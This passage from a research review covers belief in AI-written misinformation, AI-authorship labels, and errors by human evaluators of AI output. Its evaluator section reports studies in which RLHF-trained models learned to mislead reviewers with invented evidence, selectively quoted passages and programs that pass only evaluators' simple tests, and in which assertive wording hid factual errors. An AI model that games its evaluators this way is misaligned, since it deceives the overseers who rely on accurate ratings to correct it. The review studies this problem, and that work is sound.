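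Valenzuela and Herasimenka, two of the panel's scientists, made a stronger claim in the press, writing that people now often find false AI text more believable than the truth (*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, 2026).

The rise in the credibility of false AI-written text across studies doesn't support the claim that people believe it more than true text. Suppose early studies found false AI text 0.5 standard deviations less believable than true text, and later ones found it 0.2 less believable. False AI text would have become more credible, but people would still believe true text more. A trend across studies can also arise because researchers have moved on to different topics or questions.

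Whether the 60 effects help answer this question depends on what each one compares. An effect could be the difference between false AI text and true text, between AI and human falsehoods, or between readers who did and did not see a warning. Neither the Council's summary nor the press article breaks the effects down this way. The total also covers images, videos and countermeasures, so only some of the effects can bear on whether people believe false text because an AI wrote it.

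The individual experiments are evidence against the press claim. Readers of the tweets accepted 11% of GPT-3's falsehoods, compared with 72% of the true tweets by people. In the European survey, GPT-4o's fake stories averaged 2.18, well below the real stories by either author. People may believe false AI text more than the truth in some studies, especially if the researchers chose plausible falsehoods and surprising truths, but specific results would be needed to show this.

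The panel also reviewed ways of protecting readers. Information given before people see a falsehood, such as a reminder that AI systems make errors, worked most consistently. Valenzuela and Herasimenka estimate that it reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied widely.

Getting people to believe fewer falsehoods is only an improvement if they don't also lose trust in what is true. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how to make political disinformation or art with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Viewers then classified more news as false but were no better at telling true from false. This effect would look like an improvement in a study that tested only falsehoods.

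In two experiments with 1,223 people, Spearing and colleagues found that warning people in advance reduced their general trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. Debunking the article afterwards did significantly reduce its influence.

### Is fluency the cause?

Spitale and colleagues suggest that people may have believed GPT-3's true tweets so often because they were easy to read. Participants judged GPT-3's tweets faster than human ones, in 20.4 seconds on average compared with 26.2. They also accepted more of GPT-3's tweets, whether true or false, as one would expect if people took ease of reading as a sign of truth. But none of the experiments discussed here tested whether AI text is more believable because it is easier to read.

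Other explanations fit equally well. For example, readers may have judged GPT-3's tweets faster because the claims were clearer, even if the sentences were no easier to read. GPT-3 wrote in response to prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real", so its tweets probably made one clear point. A person's tweet may be a joke or a reply to somebody else, and readers may need longer to work out what it claims.

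The phrase "fluency trap" comes from Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, an earlier paper from the same platform as the two studies of LLM-generated news. They argue that GPT-4's fluent writing leads people to mistake it for human text, but they did not measure grammar, vocabulary or sentence length, or ask readers how easy the texts were. Their evidence is 918 judgments spread over seven models, in which GPT-4's texts scored 0.20 on a scale from human (0) to machine (1) and the next most human-seeming model scored 0.44. GPT-4's lead disappeared in *Can Humans Tell?*, which drew on more judgments and found scores between 0.44 and 0.55 for all six models.

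The European survey is also a weak test. GPT-4o wrote its news items in English, and local experts translated them along with the human-written ones, so most participants read a human translator's sentences. If GPT-4o's advantage lies in its choice of words, translation may have removed some of it.

To test directly whether fluency explains any advantage of AI text, researchers could have a person and a language model each write an easy-to-read and a hard-to-read version of the same false claims. They would check with separate readers that the two easy versions were equally easy. If people believed the easy versions more and authorship made no further difference, fluency would be a good explanation. If people still believed the AI's versions more at the same level of difficulty, the cause would have to be something else, such as a confident tone or better-chosen details.

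### Later memory

None of these experiments compared what people later remembered from AI-written and human-written falsehoods. Participants judged each text straight away and had no follow-up.

Readers' first judgments of a text may not predict what they believe later. They might doubt two texts equally at first, but remember the claims in one better and forget that they had doubted them. Fluent writing could make this more likely, or it could make a text so unremarkable that people forget it sooner. The earlier memory experiments can't settle this, because none compared an AI-written account with a human-written one containing the same errors.

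The police-report experiment would be easy to adapt. Half the participants would read a report written by an officer and half one written by a language model, with the same false details in both. A memory test a week later would show whether authorship affected how many of those details people remembered as part of the incident.

The authorship comparisons also used only falsehoods that researchers had asked for or collected. But people usually encounter a hallucination as one wrong detail in a mostly accurate answer to their own question. They may have little reason to suspect that detail, and the accurate sentences around it may make it more credible. These experiments did not test whether people would accept the same error as readily in an answer written by a person.

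## Whether knowing that a text comes from AI protects the reader

Readers in the authorship comparisons did not know who had written each text. Lawmakers in China and the European Union want to require labels that tell readers when content is AI-generated, partly in the hope that people will examine it more critically. To test whether such labels protect readers, researchers give everyone the same text and vary only the stated author.

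### The same article by "Alex Kennedy" and by "ChatGPT"

Spearing and colleagues varied the byline in their two US experiments on warnings and debunking. Participants read an article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it, as a propagandist might. Some participants saw the byline "Alex Kennedy" and others saw "ChatGPT". The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold so that nobody would miss it.

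In the first experiment, participants read a one-sided 529-word essay, while the control group read an article about a fictional radio host. For the second, the researchers asked ChatGPT for misleading claims with invented experts and statistics, tested 20 of them on other people and kept the seven most persuasive. One was that a professor, who does not exist, had shown that tax incentives for technology start-ups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The control group in this experiment read three neutral statements about economics.

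After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 10, such as that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. Their average rating was the measure of misinformation reliance. The statements are contested political opinions, and nobody asked participants whether they believed in the professor, so the score also captures people who were simply persuaded by a one-sided argument.

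The table shows how far each group's reliance exceeded the control group's, in standard deviations. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics, on the assumption that the groups were of equal size.

| What participants read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Article by "Alex Kennedy" | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Article by "ChatGPT" | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| "ChatGPT" article, then a disclaimer | 0.58 | – |
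| Warning about AI, then "ChatGPT" article | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| "ChatGPT" article, then a correction | – | 0.48 |
| Warning, "ChatGPT" article, correction | – | 0.20 |

The article influenced people under both bylines, and its influence did not differ significantly between them in either experiment (p = 0.161 and p = 0.196). Either the byline makes no difference, or groups of about 100 were too small to reveal one. Spearing and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 2.48 times as likely if the byline made no difference as if it made one in the first experiment, and 3.10 times as likely in the second. Someone who began with even odds should be 71% sure that the byline makes no difference after seeing only the first result, or 76% sure after seeing only the second. By convention, a factor below 3 is "anecdotal" evidence,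 so the first result is anecdotal and the second is just above the cutoff.

There is better evidence against the narrower idea that a ChatGPT byline protects readers. In both experiments, people relied on the article slightly more when they thought ChatGPT had written it. The pooled difference is about 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.38). The byline may have had no effect or made the article a little more convincing, but it probably didn't protect readers much. However, Alex Kennedy was a stranger with no credentials, and a well-known economist's name might have persuaded more people than ChatGPT's did.

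### Disclaimers, praise, warnings and corrections

In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others read a passage before the article that praised AI for its large amount of data and its safeguards. Neither text had a significant effect on people's trust in AI or their reliance on the article.

Other research on disclaimers is similarly discouraging. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-written science texts, in which the type of disclaimer did not affect how people perceived the text. In the third experiment, disclaimers about AI's strengths and disclaimers about its limitations both raised some credibility ratings. Spearing and colleagues also cite a study by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made Democrats doubt only a story that suited their politics, and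 made Republicans doubt only a story that didn't suit theirs.

The warning, which people saw before reading the article, went further than a disclaimer by explaining that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and can make completely false claims. A longer version in the second experiment added that AI can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attribute them to real or fake experts, which is what the article did.

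The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information by about 0.43 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, but it did not significantly lower reliance on the article in either.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people didn't know enough about economics to act on their distrust. A warned reader may suspect that something in the article is wrong, but she can't find the error if she doesn't know what the evidence on tax cuts shows. Readers of the faulty police reports were better able to find the errors because they had read an accurate account the day before. If so, discrediting a source should help most when people know a moderate amount about the subject, because experts can reject the falsehood anyway and people who know nothing have no counterarguments to recall.

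The researchers also consider that people may have ignored the warning because they were sure they would notice any misinformation. Some may have found that the arguments matched what they already believed.

The second experiment tested whether a correction would help, as it should if the problem was missing knowledge. After the article, some participants read a 77-word correction that said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of trickle-down economics. This reduced reliance on the article by about 0.37 standard deviations, a smaller effect than that of the individual rebuttals that followed the conspiracy conversations. Participants who got both the warning and the correction relied on the article least, and their scores did not differ significantly from the control group's.

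The table still shows an estimated effect of 0.20 for the group given the combination, about a quarter of the original effect. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the article's influence entirely, but this estimate suggests more caution, as does the Bayes factor of only 2.11 in favour of no remaining influence.

The table also makes the explanation about missing knowledge less certain. If that explanation is right, the warning should do little alone and more when a correction supplies the knowledge. But in the second experiment, the warning reduced reliance by about 0.25 standard deviations alone (p = 0.071) and by 0.28 when added to the correction (p = 0.047). Only the second reduction was significant, and barely so, but the two were almost the same size. The correction was also not significantly better than the warning. The simplest reading is that the longer warning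 helped slightly in both cases and the experiment was too small to show it reliably.

The gap between trust and reliance is therefore clear in the first experiment, where the warning lowered trust by 0.43 but reliance by only 0.07. It is much less clear in the second. The trust scores may also overstate how much people's attitudes changed. Participants read a passage about the failings of AI a few minutes before rating statements such as "I trust AI-generated content", and some may have repeated its message without believing it.

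### How much labels lower credibility

Experiments on news have mostly asked people to rate what they read. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park found that people rate a news story and its source as slightly less credible when the label names an AI instead of a human. This agrees with the modest average effect of labels in the International Panel on the Information Environment's review. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024), a meta-analysis of 30 experiments, also found a small drop in credibility, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news itself.

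The two meta-analyses differ on when the penalty is largest. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when humans had written the articles, while Wang and Huang found that evaluations were lowered more when machines had. The outcomes are not identical, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely much on either pattern.

Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies and found no consistent "AI penalty". They counted the studies that found a difference instead of averaging the effect sizes, and counting tends to miss small effects. The median study had about 336 participants. An experiment with two groups of 168 would fail to detect a true difference of 0.15 standard deviations about seven times in ten, so there could be a small average penalty even though many studies found none.

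The wording of the label seems to matter. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or human-written. Most assumed that an AI had done all the work, and this added doubt disappeared when the researchers described a smaller role for the AI, such as improving clarity. Labelling false headlines as false lowered ratings of their accuracy and people's willingness to share them by 0.56 points.

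### How much labels change minds

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) ran the best test of both outcomes together, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*. In mid-2024, they showed an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC web page, to 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. For about half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

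The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy. Support for the policy hardly changed (−0.022, p = 0.616). The 95% confidence interval for the change in support runs from about −0.11 to 0.06, so the label is unlikely to have affected support as much as it affected perceived accuracy.

However, everyone read a version of the article, so it is unclear whether the article changed anyone's support. If it didn't, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce. The researchers suggest that views on such policies are too stable for a single article to shift.

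Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* by measuring support before and after people read a message. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four policies that few people have strong opinions about, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. They attributed the message to an "expert AI model", a human policy expert or nobody. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

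The AI label made almost no difference to that rise. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Compared with the human label, the estimated difference was −1.04 points (interval −2.89 to 0.80), so a modest penalty is possible. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. Most participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

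Labels also didn't lower ratings of the messages' accuracy, unlike in the British experiment. Calling the AI an expert may have offset the usual distrust. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment shows that sound arguments remain persuasive when labeled. Applying this finding to false claims requires evidence from the trickle-down experiments.

However, some evidence suggests that people are less persuaded by a text when they know it comes from AI. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans real health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. People found the messages less credible when they were labelled as AI-generated, and retained 17% less of the information. The label may have made people read less attentively, which would reduce what they learn from true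 and false messages alike. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, in which a conversation with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking with a human.

A larger body of evidence suggests that such differences are small or absent on average. Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*. They found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, although AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do.

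### A label that made false posts more credible

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) report that an AI label favoured falsehoods instead of lowering belief in everything equally. They had GPT-4 write eight science posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each of 433 people in China rated all eight on a five-point scale. A random selection of the posts appeared under a red notice stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

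The published coefficients imply that the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by 0.71. People rated true posts 0.84 points above false ones without the notice, but 0.09 points below them with it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The notice therefore left people unable to tell true posts from false ones, mostly because it made the false ones seem more credible.

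Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made people think of machines as objective, which increased belief in the rumours, and as cold, which reduced belief in the accurate explanations. They didn't measure either impression. They also suggest that favourable attitudes towards AI in China may have contributed. Consistent with this, for the food posts, the label raised belief in rumours less among people with more negative attitudes towards AI.

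This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it rests on four false posts and the effect was very uneven. The label raised credibility by about 1.05 points for the two posts about food, which implies a rise of only around 0.4 for the other two. Lin and Zhang checked whether some posts were more credible than others, but that doesn't show whether the label affected some posts more than others. If one food rumour happened to sound like something a computer would know, that post could account for much of the average effect.

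### Why ratings and influence come apart

Most of these results fit together if we distinguish how people rate a source from how much its writing influences them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that measured both. People who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its author as less competent, but they were as willing as before to use the advice.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a new tax has raised unemployment, and then reads a news story that reports it has. If she thinks a journalist is four times as likely to report this when it is true as when it is false, she should now be 80% sure. If a label then tells her that an AI wrote the story, and she lowers the ratio to three, she should be 75% sure. She would rate the AI as less credible than a journalist, but its story would still have raised her confidence by 25 percentage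 points, compared with 30 for a journalist's.

The label matters even less if the story contains an argument the reader can follow, for example that a tax makes each worker more expensive to employ, because knowing that AI wrote the argument doesn't make it better or worse. Labels matter much more for pictures, because a photograph is evidence mainly if a camera recorded the scene. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments.

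This reasoning doesn't explain how readers responded to the claim about the professor and the 30% rise in patents. The claim wasn't an argument, and readers had only the author's word for it. A ChatGPT byline should have made them doubt it, especially after a warning about invented experts. Perhaps they treated the professor as the source and forgot about ChatGPT.

Small effects of a label on a text's influence would also be very hard to detect. If a label removed a tenth of the trickle-down article's effect in the first experiment, researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. The studies can't rule out a benefit of that size, but it would leave readers almost as misled as they would be without a label.

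A label's effect could weaken further over time. Spearing and colleagues measured reliance about a minute after people finished reading, when the byline was still fresh in their memory. A reader who discounts an AI-written claim today may stop discounting it next month if they no longer remember that it came from AI. None of these experiments tested people again after a delay.

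## Errors by people who evaluate AI text

Evaluators know that the text they are reading comes from a language model, and their job is to rate it or check it for mistakes. Developers use many of these ratings to train later versions of the model, so an evaluator's mistake can affect text that millions of people read.

### How ratings become a training signal

A typical evaluator sees a question with two answers from a language model and marks the better one. Others score each answer or list its errors. The developer uses many of these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

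In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can go wrong even if every step works as designed. The developer wants correct answers, but evaluators can only reward answers that look correct to them in the time they have. The reward model learns to reproduce the evaluators' judgments, including their mistakes.

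Suppose a language model gives two answers to a question about sleep. One correctly says the evidence is mixed, and the other cites an invented statistic. If most evaluators prefer the answer with the statistic, the reward model will predict high ratings for similar answers, and the language model will learn to write more of them.

### Passing an error and absorbing it

An evaluator passes an error if she doesn't mark it during a review. She absorbs it if she comes to believe it and later uses it as a standard for judging other text. She can pass an error without absorbing it, for example if she runs out of time and then forgets the claim. She might also absorb an error she marked, if she later remembers the claim but forgets that she rejected it.

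An evaluator who doesn't know a subject affects training differently from one who believes something false about it. Suppose she compares a correct answer with an equally well-written one that contains a false claim. If she knows nothing about the subject, she will pick the correct answer about half the time, so her ratings add noise but don't favour the falsehood. If she believes the false claim, she will usually pick the wrong answer, and her ratings will push the model towards repeating the claim.

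In the robbery study, people accepted 10.8% of the false details without an interview and 36.4% after an interview by the misleading GPT-4 chatbot. If the same rates applied to evaluators judging 1,000 false statements from memory, they would accept 108 if the claims were new to them and 364 if a chatbot had misled them about the claims in earlier work.

Developers can ask several people to rate the same text, but this helps less when those people have absorbed errors. If three evaluators judge each statement independently and the majority decides, the number of accepted statements falls from 108 to about 32, but only from 364 to about 301 when the evaluators have absorbed errors. A majority vote would help even less if the evaluators shared the same false beliefs, as they may if they have all read the same model's output.

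These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how often evaluators absorb errors.

### Assertive wording hides factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder for evaluators to notice. The researchers had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

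| Style of response | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Dividing the crowdworkers' error rate by the researchers' suggests that the crowdworkers noticed about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% in assertive ones. The true shares could be lower, because the crowdworkers may have marked errors in some correct responses.

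The error rates the researchers found are imprecise. They checked 300 responses for each type of error, split across five styles, so 24.6% probably represents about 14 responses. They also knew what they were testing. The study therefore doesn't establish that assertive responses contained more errors than cautious ones. But crowdworkers reported errors at less than a third of the rate for cautious responses, and nothing suggests that the real error rate also fell.

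The crowdworkers' instructions asked them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. However, they were paid only 60 pence to look for seven kinds of error in two responses. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Few people could check every fact in two product descriptions in that time.

Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each response. More assertive responses tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. A developer who trained a model on such scores might therefore get more confident answers without getting more accurate ones.

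### Wrong answers that evaluators approved

Wen and colleagues tested how training a model on ratings affects the people who evaluate its answers. They hired 35 people through Upwork, a website for freelancers, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each question had two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. The evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

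Ten students with experience programming in Python judged whether programs were correct. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The table shows how often they approved outputs that were wrong.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
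|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, trained on a stand-in for ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They had noticed that evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

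Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. After the models' training, evaluators approved more than half of the wrong answers to questions with two possible answers, which is worse than if they had guessed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval, the model misled people far less often. This suggests that weaknesses in the ratings caused the problem.

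Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. An evaluator who looks up such a quotation will find it in the passage and may take that as confirmation.

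The programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on running tests. One program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

Evaluators had the passage open, but in three minutes they could only search it for the relevant part. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people need around 15 minutes to read. The people who had originally established the correct answers had no time limit. The experiment tested evaluators in a hurry, and they might have done much better with an hour for each question.

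Both models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A stronger model would answer more of these questions correctly, but its errors could be harder to find.

### Evaluators of newer models

Recent studies of AI output often report how well their evaluators agreed. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators looked for hallucinations in replies from 17 models, using verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

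Verified answers make evaluating AI replies much easier, because annotators can compare each reply with the answer instead of relying on what they know. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are accurate, since two annotators who believed the same false claim would agree about it.

Developers also use AI systems as graders. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests whether models correct a user's false claims about a picture. Two experts from the research team labelled 360 replies from 20 models and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.859. Two AI graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the individual experts almost as well (0.832 to 0.855). The AI graders agreed with each other even more closely, at 0.960. They may have applied the criterion more consistently than the experts, or made the same mistakes.

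Measuring evaluators' accuracy requires checking their work more carefully than they did. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked the annotations on an older collection of AI-written summaries, using a language model to suggest possible errors and human annotators to decide which were real. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with the source, 128 contained inconsistencies. The total number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier annotators had missed almost a quarter of them.

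The earlier annotators had passed a qualification test and earned about $12 an hour, according to *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022). But they agreed only moderately on whether a summary contained any factual error (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For errors that misrepresented something in the source, agreement was 0.19.

The new count of 128 faulty summaries also depends on how human annotators judged AI output. It is too high if they accepted some of the language model's false alarms. In some cases they couldn't tell whether a suggested error was real.

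Human review can still remove most errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, longer than the crowdworkers typically spent on two responses.

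### Checking with an AI's help

An evaluator without time to check a claim may ask another AI system about it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied how such help affects ordinary readers. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, a third saw fact-checks by a person, and a fourth could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

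ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but poor at recognising true ones.

| Headlines | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues asked about half of their participants to judge whether each headline was accurate. They measured these participants' discernment, the percentage of true headlines they believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks by humans raised discernment by 18 points.

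The human fact-checks always gave the right verdict and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers collected that group's answers a year later, too. The comparison therefore shows that accurate fact-checks help, but not that people trust a human more than an AI that gives the same verdict.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labeled false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it gave uncertain answers about rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because people took a phrase such as "it is possible that" as mild support. Belief in the 18 false headlines that it correctly labeled false did not fall significantly. These comparisons were exploratory, and the one for uncertain answers used only two headlines.

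When ChatGPT correctly rejected a false headline, people who chose to see the fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who chose not to. This doesn't show that the fact-check misled them, since they may have chosen to see it because they already found the headline plausible, and then ignored the answer.

ChatGPT's fact-checks came from GPT-3.5, an early version that could not look up recent news. Current systems that search the web should make fewer of these mistakes, but evaluators could find the remaining ones harder to notice because the assistant is usually right.

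### Whether AI help leaves people better at judging alone

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from accurate help. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fake. They discussed four items with GPT-4o, judged those items again, and then judged new ones without help. GPT-4o could search the web, and before the study the researchers removed the items it got wrong.

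Talking with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 points. But on new items that they judged alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from fake items.

Tiredness after the conversations, or a habit of letting GPT-4o do the checking, would fit this pattern better than a lasting loss of skill. A lasting loss should have affected people's judgments at the start of each session, before any help, as much as the later ones. Accuracy on those initial judgments fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance (p = 0.127).

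Rani and colleagues also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so the decline could have come from boredom or from harder items in the later sessions. The study gives no sign that the conversations taught people to spot fake news, but it is weaker evidence that the conversations made them worse at it.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether they had improved. Eighteen of them began the study sceptical of the AI and grew more confident that it was teaching them something, although the group as a whole had not improved. An employer who asked evaluators whether an AI assistant had improved their judgment could be similarly misled.

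### Judging before seeing AI advice

One way to stop an AI's mistakes from influencing a person's judgment is to collect that judgment before the person sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice. In the usual arrangement, one person sees the AI's advice and then makes the final decision.

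Let *p* be the probability that a person judges a case correctly, and *a* the probability that the AI does. If everyone's errors are independent, the probability that the procedure gives the right answer is

*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The first term covers cases that both the person and the AI get right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%.

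In practice, the errors are not independent, because people often misjudge the same cases as the AI. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, the accuracy in the example falls to about 80%.

People who see the AI's advice make a different mistake, which is to reject correct advice too often. When a correct AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. They rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. In the example, this gives an accuracy of about 75%, four points lower than judging separately.

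The actual gain was similar. Berger and colleagues compared the two arrangements in ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and judging the headlines from DeVerna's experiment. Separate judgment was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45.

This advantage depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those two figures stayed the same, the procedure would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

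Separate judgment also takes more work, since the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from asking another human. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the same procedure with a majority vote among people. The procedure was up to 10 points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, so the extra human work can't explain all of its success.

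The second person also has to be competent, because someone who is close to guessing can't reliably settle a disagreement. When the AI explained its advice, separate judgment did worse in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right 51% of the time.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining judgments from earlier experiments, so they have not shown how it works in a real workplace. The tasks also offered only two choices, such as real or fake, but evaluators often have to rate a long answer that is partly right.

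A developer could hide an AI grader's verdict until the evaluator has given a rating. This would protect the evaluator from the grader's mistakes, but the text under review could still mislead them. Wen's evaluators saw no separate AI advice, and the model's own arguments misled them. For questions with a definite answer, evaluators could write down their own answer before reading the model's, although this would take more time.

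### From lay readers to paid evaluators

The experiments on memory and belief mostly involved people who had no particular reason to look for errors and could not look anything up. Evaluators have more reason to look for errors and are better able to look things up. Looking for errors helped readers of the faulty police reports, and it also weakens the effect of repetition. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, repetition had an average effect of g = 0.10 when people judged the truth of a statement at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they just read or listened.

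Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to disappear after about two days, and an evaluator may see the same false claim again weeks later. Many evaluators also rate things other than truth, such as whether an answer is helpful or well written. The experiments with an unrelated task may be a better comparison for them.

The closest evidence about professional reviewers of text comes from content moderators, who decide what social media companies should remove. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as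 true and 45.3% of the new ones.

Professional experience therefore didn't stop repetition from affecting the moderators' beliefs. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some of them to rate how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, when they first saw them. For those moderators, repetition no longer increased belief in the false headlines. Asking evaluators whether each claim is true, even when their main task is to rate style, might protect them in the same way.

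The moderators' experiments differ from the evaluation of AI text in that the headlines didn't come from a language model and the final judgments came soon after the first exposure. The effect of about three percentage points was also much smaller than in the robbery interviews, where a chatbot defended the falsehoods. The rates from those interviews would probably overstate how many false statements a paid evaluator comes to believe from ordinary AI text.

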